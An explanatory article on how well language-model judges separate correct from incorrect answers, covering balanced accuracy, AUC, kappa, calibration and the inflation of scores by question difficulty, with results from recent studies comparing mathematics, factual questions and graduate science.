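# LLM judges of factual answers: why they separate right from wrong in some subjects and not in others

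## What does it mean for a judge to tell right answers from wrong ones?

Developers and researchers measure language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by asking them questions and counting the right answers. Marking by human experts is slow and expensive, so a second language model often does it instead, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). In the simplest version, the judge receives a question and one answer from another model, the answering model, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a score, say from 1 to 10. These marks inform model comparisons and release decisions, and some developers also train models on them. How far the marks can be trusted depends on the subject. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, found that the same judge separated right from wrong answers usefully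 on factual questions but no better than chance on research mathematics.

A simpler program could do the marking if every question had only one correct string of characters, but few do. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose listed answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model could also answer correctly with "the FBI" or "F.B.I." *PoTRE* (2026) lists correct answers that exact matching rejected, including 7/5 where the key had 1.4. Rules can handle many equivalent mathematical expressions, but nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found that on 400 trivia questions, exact matching agreed with human marking 26 percentage points less often than human graders agreed with each other.

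Multiple choice avoids the problem, but a model can sometimes pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to do this. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. Free-text answers remove that shortcut, but they need a grader that can interpret them.

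### Marking with and without an answer key

Judging can refer to two different jobs. One is reference-based grading, in which the judge also receives a reference answer, which the test's makers take as correct, and decides whether the candidate answer means the same thing. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very large document collections, explicitly instructs the judge to decide whether the two answers are equivalent without trying to solve the problem.

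A reference-free judge sees the question and the response but no reference answer, so it has to work out for itself what counts as correct. Chandak and colleagues formally define a reference-based judge as deciding whether the response is equivalent to the reference answer, given the question. A reference-free judge instead decides whether the response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question, without being given that set. The same model can do much better at the first task than at the second.

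Reference-free judging is harder, but it matters more in practice because a judge is most useful where no answer key exists. Checking the judge still requires an answer key or human graders for at least a sample of answers. All the measures below start from a sample graded this way.

### Two error rates

Take a judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect". Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is 1 − TNR, the share of incorrect answers that get through. Medicine uses the names sensitivity and specificity for TPR and TNR. Balanced accuracy is their average:

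balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Raw agreement, the more familiar measure, is the share of all verdicts that match the truth. It weights the two rates by the proportions of right and wrong answers in the sample, so it can be high even when a judge can't tell them apart. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 80% of the time, but its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

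*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from safety testing, where the judge looks for rule violations instead of correct answers. Violations made up 8.3% of 1,000 responses. One judge caught 76% of them and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses; the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher raw agreement than the first (0.90 to 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 to 0.81). A judge that never flagged anything would have had higher raw agreement than either, at about 0.92.

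There is also a reason to care about the two rates that has to do with what the marks are for. If a share x of a model's answers is correct, the judge will report a share of

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

so a true difference between two models comes out multiplied by TPR − FPR. Statisticians call that factor Youden's J, and it is balanced accuracy on another scale (J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1). Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Two models that are right 70% and 80% of the time will appear to be right 72% and 78% of the time, and a ten-point lead has become six. This assumes that the judge makes its errors at the same rates for both models, which is not guaranteed.

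In a simulation of 100,000 cases, Collot and colleagues used different measures to choose among three judges, each of which ranked five models. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, and raw agreement did so 67.5% of the time. The judges' error rates were drawn at random from the full range between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any a developer would consider, and the size of the advantage may not hold for judges used in practice.

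### From verdicts to scores

Many judges return a score, and turning it into a verdict requires choosing a cut-off. The AUC, or area under the curve, avoids that choice. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the cut-off moves, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to score higher. Chen and colleagues use the AUC to measure discriminability, which is how well a judge's scores separate correct from incorrect answers.

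It is easy to compute by hand. Say a judge gives three correct answers the scores 9, 8 and 5, and two incorrect answers the scores 7 and 5. That makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

| Score of the correct answer | Against the wrong answer scored 7 | Against the wrong answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | ½ |

The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUC is 0.75. A cut-off at 8 would accept two of the three correct answers and neither wrong one, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. A cut-off at 7 would also accept one wrong answer, lowering balanced accuracy to 0.58. The AUC covers all the cut-offs, which makes it suitable for comparing judges but little help in predicting how a judge will do at the one cut-off a developer uses.

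For a plain yes/no verdict the AUC and balanced accuracy are the same number. Count acceptance as a score of 1 and rejection as 0, and draw one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct one wins outright when the judge accepts it and rejects the other, which happens with probability TPR × TNR. The two tie when the judge accepts both, with probability TPR × (1 − TNR), or rejects both, with probability (1 − TPR) × TNR. Adding the wins and half the ties gives

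TPR × TNR + ½ [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = (TPR + TNR) / 2

The judge that accepts everything produces nothing but ties, hence 0.5.

The AUC does not depend directly on the proportion of right answers in the sample, and rescaling the scores does not change it as long as their order stays the same. It does depend on which answers are paired. Pairing answers across different questions (the marginal AUC) can give a much higher figure than pairing only answers to the same question (the within-question AUC), because some questions are easier than others.

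### Agreement beyond chance

Another common repair for raw agreement is Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two markers would reach by luck if each kept handing out "correct" and "incorrect" in its usual proportions:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. The judge that accepts everything gets 0, since luck would also produce its 80%. But kappa has a weakness, which is that it also depends on the share of answers that are right. The table compares the judge that accepts everything with a useful one (TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7) on three samples that differ only in that share.

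| Judge | Share of answers that are right | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 95% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7 | 80% | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7 | 95% | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

As right answers become more common, the useful judge's raw agreement rises and its kappa falls, although the judge has not changed. On the last sample, the useless judge even has higher raw agreement than the useful one. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it falls in this way, and because it was built to compare two fallible markers, whereas here one side is the truth. Kappa is still useful for detecting inflated agreement figures, and much of the published evidence is reported as kappa.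 Thakur and colleagues used a similar measure, Scott's pi, on judges that had reference answers. One of these, Llama-3 8B, agreed with human graders well over 80% of the time but had a Scott's pi of only 0.59. Most of their judges also tended to mark answers "correct" when in doubt, which raises raw agreement when most answers are right.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the broadest survey of the problem, covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments collected in March and April 2026. The judges picked the better of two responses on three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons, scored against human preferences), JudgeBench (350 items, scored against objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response). Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark, by an average of 38.6 percentage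 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench by kappa, had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51.

The gap on MT-Bench between a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51 probably overstates the role of luck. Norman and colleagues left out the comparisons that humans had called a tie when they computed raw agreement, but apparently kept them in for kappa. If the three labels were equally common, correcting 0.85 for chance would give a kappa of about 0.78, so a good part of the drop to 0.51 must have another cause, most likely the ties. JudgeBench is closer to the subject here because its labels record which answer is correct. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, with a raw agreement of 0.66, to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, with a raw agreement of 0.96. Mixtral was therefore right about two times out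 of three, while tossing a coin between the two answers would be right about half the time.

The judges' ranking also changed from one benchmark to the next. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so its success at predicting what people prefer was not evidence that it could spot the correct answer. Norman and colleagues suppressed or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and the same models might do better with it switched on.

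### Steady judges and calibrated judges

Two other properties are easy to confuse with discriminability. One is consistency, which is whether a judge repeats its verdict when it sees the same answer again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this from systematic bias, sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between different judges. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Such random variation makes a judge worse at separating right answers from wrong ones and pulls its AUC towards 0.5.

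A judge can be consistent, however, without telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer is perfectly consistent. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest tendency to favour a response for its place in the pair, and its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges that scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but LLaMA-3-8B tracked human ratings less well. On mathematics, its correlation with them was 0.03, against 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

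A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely to be right are right. A calibrated judge may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 80% of the answers in a sample are right, a judge that gives every answer a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. A judge that gives 99% to every correct answer and 98% to every incorrect one has an AUC of 1, but its probabilities are badly misleading because it rates wrong answers as almost certainly right.

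Researchers disagree about whether calibration or the AUC matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers the AUC less useful in deployment because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers the AUC because the confidence a model reports about itself is often on the wrong scale, while the ordering may still be informative. The AUC seems the better measure for a judge that gives marks from 1 to 10, since a mark of 7 is not a probability. A developer who needs probabilities can use a sample of labelled answers to find what share of those marked 7 were right. If the marks do not separate right from wrong, that share will be about the same for a 7 as for a 3.

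## How much does the signal differ between mathematics, factual questions and graduate science?

Chen and colleagues collected their judgments during runs of SkillOpt (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a program that adapts a language model to a task without retraining it. SkillOpt repeatedly edits a short document of instructions, called a skill, and keeps a new version only if the model then scores higher on a separate set of questions. Those scores come from an answer key or another automatic check, so the method works only for tasks that have one. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a reference-free judge could replace that check. They had Claude Haiku answer the questions and Claude Sonnet, a larger model from the same developer, score the answers. They logged Sonnet's scores but did not use them to decide which instructions to keep. If they had, SkillOpt would have begun to select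 for answers that Sonnet scored highly, and the log would no longer have shown how well Sonnet judges ordinary answers.

The questions came from three sets: research-level mathematics questions with five answer options, factual questions with free-text answers, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. On the multiple-choice sets, Sonnet had to see the content of the chosen option. An early version of the experiment passed on only the option's letter, and that alone made the judge look useless.

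| Question set | Format | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Marginal AUC | Standard error (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Five options | 87 | 123 | 0.457 | 0.04 |
| Factual questions | Free text | 223 | 137 | 0.855 | 0.02 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 141 | 57 | 0.735 | 0.04 |

The standard error is roughly how much a figure would change if someone repeated the experiment with new answers. The standard errors here are calculated from the counts, using a textbook formula that treats every answer as independent.

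On research mathematics, Sonnet's AUC over these 210 answers is about one standard error below chance, which is no evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

The uncertainty for mathematics and factual questions is larger than the table shows, because Haiku answered the same questions more than once and its answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. The ranking of factual questions above GPQA-Diamond is also less certain than the gap of 0.12 suggests. Comparing only answers to the same question lowers the factual figure to 0.735. That equals the uncorrected figure for GPQA-Diamond, which can't be corrected this way because it has only one answer per question. Mathematics is at chance with either method.

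### Which questions the labels cover

Chen and colleagues do not name their mathematics and factual sets. The mathematics set is probably *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the only one of SkillOpt's benchmarks that matches its description. It turns theorems from new research papers into questions with five options, exactly one of them correct. The factual set is probably SearchQA, a collection of questions with short answers that Yang and colleagues also used. Their notes on method mention another candidate, SealQA, which tests question answering with unreliable search results.

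If the mathematics set is LiveMathematicianBench, its wrong answers are unusually hard to spot. He and colleagues gave a language model the theorem and a sketch of its proof, then had it alter the theorem. The model might change a constant or an exponent, claim more than the proof establishes, or swap one property for a closely related one, such as pointwise for uniform convergence. It might also produce a statement that is true but weaker than the theorem. Many of the questions ask for the strongest conclusion that holds, so the weaker statement counts as wrong. To reject it, a judge has to know that something stronger is provable.

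He and colleagues also replaced the correct option in some questions with a statement that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proven. On questions of this kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 43.5% to 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the rules of the test. Yang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from 37.6% to 66.9% on LiveMathematicianBench with a single accepted edit to its instructions. The edited instructions were to rank the options by strength and to prefer a justified stronger result to a true but weaker one. That edit is unlikely to have taught GPT-5.5 much mathematics. A judge that did not apply this rule could follow the mathematics and still accept wrong answers, which may partly explain Sonnet's chance-level AUC. Chen and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers by type, so the size of the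 effect is unknown.

### Four more judges

Chen and colleagues ran four judges from other developers through the same procedure to check whether the pattern was specific to Claude. They also measured each judge's competence, the share of questions it got right when answering them itself without a key. They counted an attempt as a failure if it used all 16,000 allowed tokens (word fragments) before reaching an answer.

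| Judge | Competence: factual | Competence: GPQA-Diamond | Competence: mathematics | AUC: factual | AUC: GPQA-Diamond | AUC: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 80% | 73% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| MiMo-7B | 42% | 42% | 11% | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 35% | 37% | 14% | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-7B | 33% | 26% | 21% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

These are marginal AUCs. Chen and colleagues had not kept the individual scores that a within-question figure requires.

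The signal is strongest on factual questions for all four judges, but graduate science is not always second, since MiMo-7B did worse on it than on mathematics. The three small judges are at or near chance on graduate science (GPQA-Diamond). This is a little surprising for MiMo-7B and DeepSeek-8B, which answered 42% and 37% of the questions correctly when guessing would give 25%. The "fair" result on graduate science therefore comes from Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-flash, and is not a reason to use a 7B model as a judge.

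DeepSeek-V4-flash is the most useful comparison because its AUC varies so much, from 0.76 on GPQA-Diamond to 0.31 on mathematics. The judge is the same and both sets are multiple choice, so neither a difference between models nor the multiple-choice format by itself can explain the drop. Its competence also fell, from 73% to 8%. The 8% is a lower bound, since three quarters of its attempts at the mathematics ended without an answer, but *SkillFocus* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also found a mathematics score below the 20% expected from guessing. Without a skill, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 14.4% on LiveMathematicianBench. It scored 64.5% on SearchQA, well below the 80% that Chen and colleagues report for their factual set. Differences in scoring, question selection or benchmark could explain that gap.

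The AUC of 0.31 is well below chance, although Chen and colleagues describe all four mathematics results as near-random. The incorrect answer gets the higher score in about 69% of pairs, so anyone who knew this could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.69. Qwen-7B's AUC is similar, at 0.32. If these judges scored about as many answers as Sonnet did, both results are more than four standard errors below chance, though repeated answers to the same questions would again weaken that evidence. A reversed signal can arise when the judge and the answering model favor the same wrong options. For a developer who doesn't know about it, a reversed signal is worse than none, because choosing the highest-scoring answer then works worse than choosing at random.

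### What the comparison cannot separate

The factual set differs from the other two in format as well as subject. Only its answers are free text, so its lead may be partly due to the absence of ready-made wrong options. Testing this would require asking the same questions with and without answer options, which Chen and colleagues did not do. Sonnet also judged answers from only one model, Haiku, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than another model's.

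None of the five judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and a better judge would probably change the mathematics result most. Sonnet, answering by itself, solved 26.7% of the mathematics questions in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which is close to guessing. Yang and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to 78.4% on LiveMathematicianBench by combining an optimized skill with Codex, a program that lets the model work with files and run commands. A judge that can solve most of the questions would probably be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

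### JudgeBench puts mathematics above knowledge

An older and quite different test puts the subjects in another order. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing question sets with known answers: MMLU-Pro for knowledge, LiveBench for reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench for programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and Tan and colleagues kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They paired a correct response with an incorrect one to the same question. They also used GPT-4o-mini to help remove responses that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting, which left 350 pairs.

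The judge's task is to pick the correct response from a pair. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if the two verdicts together favour the correct response. Tan and colleagues compare the results with a guessing rate of 50%, but a score of 50% is better than random guessing under this rule. A judge that chose at random each time would pick the correct response in both rounds only 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first response would score zero.

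The judges in the table all had the same instructions, which told them to work out their own answer before comparing the two responses. The numbers are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 43 | 64 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 54 | 75 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56 | 54 | 70 | 50 |
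| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59 | 83 | 80 | 93 |
| o1-preview | 66 | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 68 | 90 | 88 | 100 |

Every judge in the table scored higher on mathematics than on knowledge, as did 14 of the 15 models and settings that Tan and colleagues ran with these instructions. The exception, Claude 3 Haiku, scored about one point lower on mathematics. There were only 56 mathematics pairs, so some of the differences could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's four-point lead is well within sampling error, but GPT-4o's 24-point lead is more than three standard errors. Five reward models, which developers train specifically to score responses, also did better on mathematics than on knowledge.

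The rankings of the other categories vary more between judges. Coding was Gemini 1.5 Pro's worst category and o3-mini's best. When o3-mini was given longer to think, by moving from its low to its high effort setting, it gained about 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but fewer than five on knowledge and on mathematics, where it had started at 84%. A plausible explanation is that extra thinking helps most when the judge can work out the answer, and does little when the answer depends on a fact the judge either knows or doesn't.

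This contradicts Chen and colleagues less directly than the category names suggest. "Knowledge" in JudgeBench means college-level exam questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry and law, so it is closer to GPQA-Diamond than to short factual questions. "Mathematics" means competition problems, which are very different from theorems in new papers. Tan and colleagues also kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which removed the ones far beyond it in every subject. If judges fail on research mathematics mainly because it is so hard for them, a test built this way would not show it.

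The best judges also now make too few errors on JudgeBench for their scores to rank subjects. Norman and colleagues measured a raw agreement of 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.6, which amounts to about 14 errors if it covers all 350 pairs. Even if all of those errors were in the knowledge category, accuracy there would still be about 91%.

### The order can reverse

In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) compared their own error detector with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored answers to competition mathematics, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro. For answers by gpt-oss-20b, its AUC was 0.92 on mathematics, 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on MMLU-Pro. For answers by the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 0.84, 0.75 and 0.67. Gemini's AUC was highest on mathematics for both models, whereas Sonnet's was lowest there. The mathematics set combines several competitions of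 unequal difficulty, which can raise a pooled AUC, so the size of Gemini's advantage on mathematics is uncertain.

Changing the answering model affected the AUC as much as changing the subject did. On the same trivia benchmark, Gemini's AUC was 0.90 when the answers came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.74 when they came from gpt-oss-20b. A very small model's mistakes are presumably easier to recognise. Sonnet's 0.855 on factual questions is respectable because it was judging answers from Haiku, which is more capable than the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the figure might not hold for answers from a stronger model.

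Judges can do better than chance even on research mathematics. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, paid academic mathematicians to write research-level problems and collected nine model-written solutions to each, four correct and five incorrect, which they checked by hand. For more than half of the original problems, no model they tried had found a correct solution. Four judges without an answer key scored each solution from 1 to 10, 64 times, and reached AUCs between 0.66 and 0.71. The judges had worked steps to check, and averaging 64 scores removes much of the random variation in a single score. The solutions also came from five models and systems, some much stronger than others, so recognising the style of the stronger ones might have helped the judges.

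One of those judges, GPT-OSS-20B, also graded three other mathematics sets. Its AUC was 0.69 on both the research problems and a set of contest problems called Daft-Math, but only 0.51 and 0.49 on two sets of graduate-level questions that Son and colleagues had derived from published papers. For those two sets, they treated the answers that three strong models agreed on as correct, and had a language model mark the solutions against them. Errors in that marking would pull any AUC towards 0.5, but they can't fully explain GPT-OSS-20B's low scores, because another method got 0.62 and 0.70 on the same sets. That method gives a model the candidate solution as a worked example and measures how well the model then solves related problems.

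Subject alone does not determine how strong the signal is. The same judge can be useful on one set of mathematics questions and useless on another. GPT-OSS-20B's results within mathematics range from 0.49 to 0.69, a wider spread than the gap between factual questions and graduate science in Sonnet's results. The low results come from questions that the judge itself did badly on, or whose wrong options were written to look like theorems. Whether the subject itself makes a difference is an open question, because none of these experiments varies it while keeping the format, the answering model and the difficulty for the judge the same.

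## How much of a high score comes from question difficulty?

A judge can reach a high marginal AUC without assessing the answers. Most correct answers in a sample come from easy questions, and most incorrect ones come from hard questions. A judge that gives high marks whenever a question looks easy will therefore give most of its high marks to correct answers.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of question difficulty with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. Every answer to the easy question scores 1 and every answer to the hard question scores 0, so the score depends only on the question. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs.

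| Correct answer comes from | Incorrect answer comes from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 90, so the marginal AUC is 0.90. The within-question AUC is 0.50 because it uses only the 18 pairs in the middle two rows, which are all ties. The gap between the two AUCs shrinks as the questions become closer in difficulty. With seven right answers to one question and three to the other, the same scores would give a marginal AUC of 0.70.

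In a real test the same-question pairs nearly vanish, because each answer has far more partners among the other questions than at home. The marginal AUC is a weighted average:

marginal AUC = (share of same-question pairs × AUC on those pairs) + (share of different-question pairs × AUC on those pairs)

Zhou and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for same-question and different-question pairs, using five models on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. Their scores measured the answering model's own certainty about each word fragment it wrote, but the same arithmetic applies to scores from a separate judge. For one measure of certainty, the AUC was 0.583 on same-question pairs and 0.801 on different-question pairs. Because 99% of the pairs were different-question pairs, the marginal AUC was 0.799, and it would have been almost the same if the score had been no better than chance within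 every question.

### A formula for the inflation

Chen and colleagues derive how much difficulty adds for an idealised judge, one that works out its own answer to the question and accepts a candidate answer only if the two match. Each question has two probabilities attached: p, that the answering model gets it right, and c, that the judge would. There are k possible answers, and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. Writing p̄ and c̄ for the averages over all questions,

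marginal AUC = ½ [1 + c̄ − (1 − c̄)/(k − 1)] + ½ Cov(p, c) × [1/p̄ − 1/((k − 1)(1 − p̄))]

The first part is the AUC of a judge whose competence is c̄ on every question, and the second is the inflation. The covariance Cov(p, c) is the average of p × c minus p̄ × c̄. It is positive when the two models tend to do better on the same questions.

With free-text answers k is practically unlimited, both fractions containing k − 1 disappear, and the formula reduces to

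marginal AUC = ½ (1 + c̄) + Cov(p, c) / (2p̄)

Suppose that p and c are both 0.9 on half of the questions and both 0.1 on the other half. Then p̄ and c̄ are 0.5, the average of p × c is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The marginal AUC is 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. Counting answers gives the same result:

| | Easy half | Hard half | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
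| Correct answers the judge accepts | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Incorrect answers the judge accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The judge accepts 82% of the correct answers and rejects all the incorrect ones, and the average of these two rates is 0.91. The within-question AUC is 0.75, the average of 0.95 and 0.55, because easy and hard questions contribute the same number of same-question pairs here.

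Unlike the judge in the two-question example, this one does grade answers. Its marginal AUC of 0.91 is high because most of the correct answers belong to questions it can solve. That figure accurately describes how well the judge would rank answers to a mix of easy and hard questions, but neither 0.91 nor the average of 0.75 shows that the judge is barely better than chance on the hard ones.

Multiple choice leaves less room for this inflation because the judge can accept a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the answering model, which happens more often on hard questions and partly cancels the effect. On GPQA-Diamond, with four options and 71% of the answers correct, the last bracket in the formula is only about 0.25, and the inflation cannot exceed about 0.03 whatever the covariance. If the answering model were right more than 75% of the time, the term would be negative and the marginal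 AUC would be too low. Real judges can exceed that limit because the formula describes a judge that only accepts or rejects, while a mark from 1 to 10 can also reflect how hard the question looks, as in the two-question example.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The within-question AUC removes any part of the score that depends on the question alone. Suppose a judge would give two answers to the same question 6 and 5 on their merits, but adds three points to each because the question looks easy. The scores become 9 and 8, and their order is unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for any amount added equally to the scores of all answers to a question.

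In practice, the marking scale has a maximum. A judge that added five points on a ten-point scale would have to give both answers a 10, and the tie would hide a difference it had detected. Through this cap, an impression of difficulty can lower the within-question AUC but can't raise it.

The measure also needs several answers to each question, including at least one correct and one incorrect, so it excludes questions that the answering model always gets right or always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues could use 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question. A within-question AUC therefore covers only questions of middling difficulty for the answering model.

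Researchers also weight the remaining questions differently. Chen and colleagues count every pair equally, so a question with five correct and five incorrect answers (25 pairs) counts more than one with nine and one (9 pairs). Zhou and colleagues mostly average over questions. The measure of certainty that scored 0.583 when they counted pairs scores 0.615 when they average this way. Two published within-question figures can differ by a few hundredths for this reason alone.

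### The size of the effect

Correcting for differences between questions lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to 0.735, removing about a third of its apparent advantage over chance. On research mathematics, the AUC moved from 0.457 to 0.489, a change well within sampling error, and neither value is better than chance. The GPQA-Diamond figure has not been corrected in this way.

In their main analysis, Chen and colleagues found a gap of 0.12 to 0.19 on factual questions. If the same gap applied to the four judges from other developers, the best of them, DeepSeek-V4-flash, would drop from 0.80 to between 0.61 and 0.68, and MiMo-7B would drop from 0.67 to between 0.48 and 0.55, or roughly chance. So whether all four judges are usable on factual questions is less certain than it looks from the marginal figures. JudgeBench does not have this problem, because each pair contains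 two responses to the same question.

Marginal AUC is not always higher than within-question AUC. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) compares methods for detecting wrong answers from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One method, HARP, had a marginal AUC of 0.775 and a within-question AUC of 0.678 on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, its marginal AUC was 0.799 and its within-question AUC was 0.827. Providing a passage may make the questions more similar in difficulty, although Sharma and colleagues do not test that explanation.

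They also found that questions can inflate a result in a second way. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test data, the detector can learn which questions tend to get wrong answers. HARP's marginal AUC was 4 to 13 points higher (on a scale of 100) with this overlap than when every test question was new.

### Predicting success without seeing an answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge could gain by looking only at the question. They recorded the activations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after each model had processed a question but before it began to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the others, and used the difference between the two averages as a simple classifier, known as a linear probe. They also trained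 a predictor that had only the text of the question.

Both learned from trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Predictor using only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

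At the upper end of the trivia results, a program that is never given an answer has about the same marginal AUC as Sonnet had on the factual questions. The questions and answering models differ, so this doesn't show that Sonnet relied on question difficulty. But a marginal AUC of 0.85 on factual questions is not, by itself, evidence that a judge can grade answers. The probe and the predictor give every answer to a question the same score, so their within-question AUC would be 0.50.

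A judge would not automatically have this information. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on tens of thousands of questions, each labelled with whether that particular model had answered it correctly. But the probe performed well after 160 examples and matched its full performance after 2,560.

The low figures on GSM8K don't rule out that difficulty inflates results in mathematics, because those probes were trained on trivia. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports probes that predict success on mathematics from activations before the answer, with AUCs above 0.7 in most settings and above 0.8 in several. The low GSM8K figures therefore seem to reflect poor transfer from trivia to mathematical reasoning. The paper also reports that success became harder to predict as GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer.

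*DRIFT* (2026) compares two versions of the same detector, one using activations from the question and the other using activations from the answer, across three model families and four question-answering benchmarks. The question version scored between 0.71 and 0.87, and the answer version between 0.76 and 0.94. In the twelve direct comparisons, the answer version scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher, so most of the marginal AUC was available before the model had answered.

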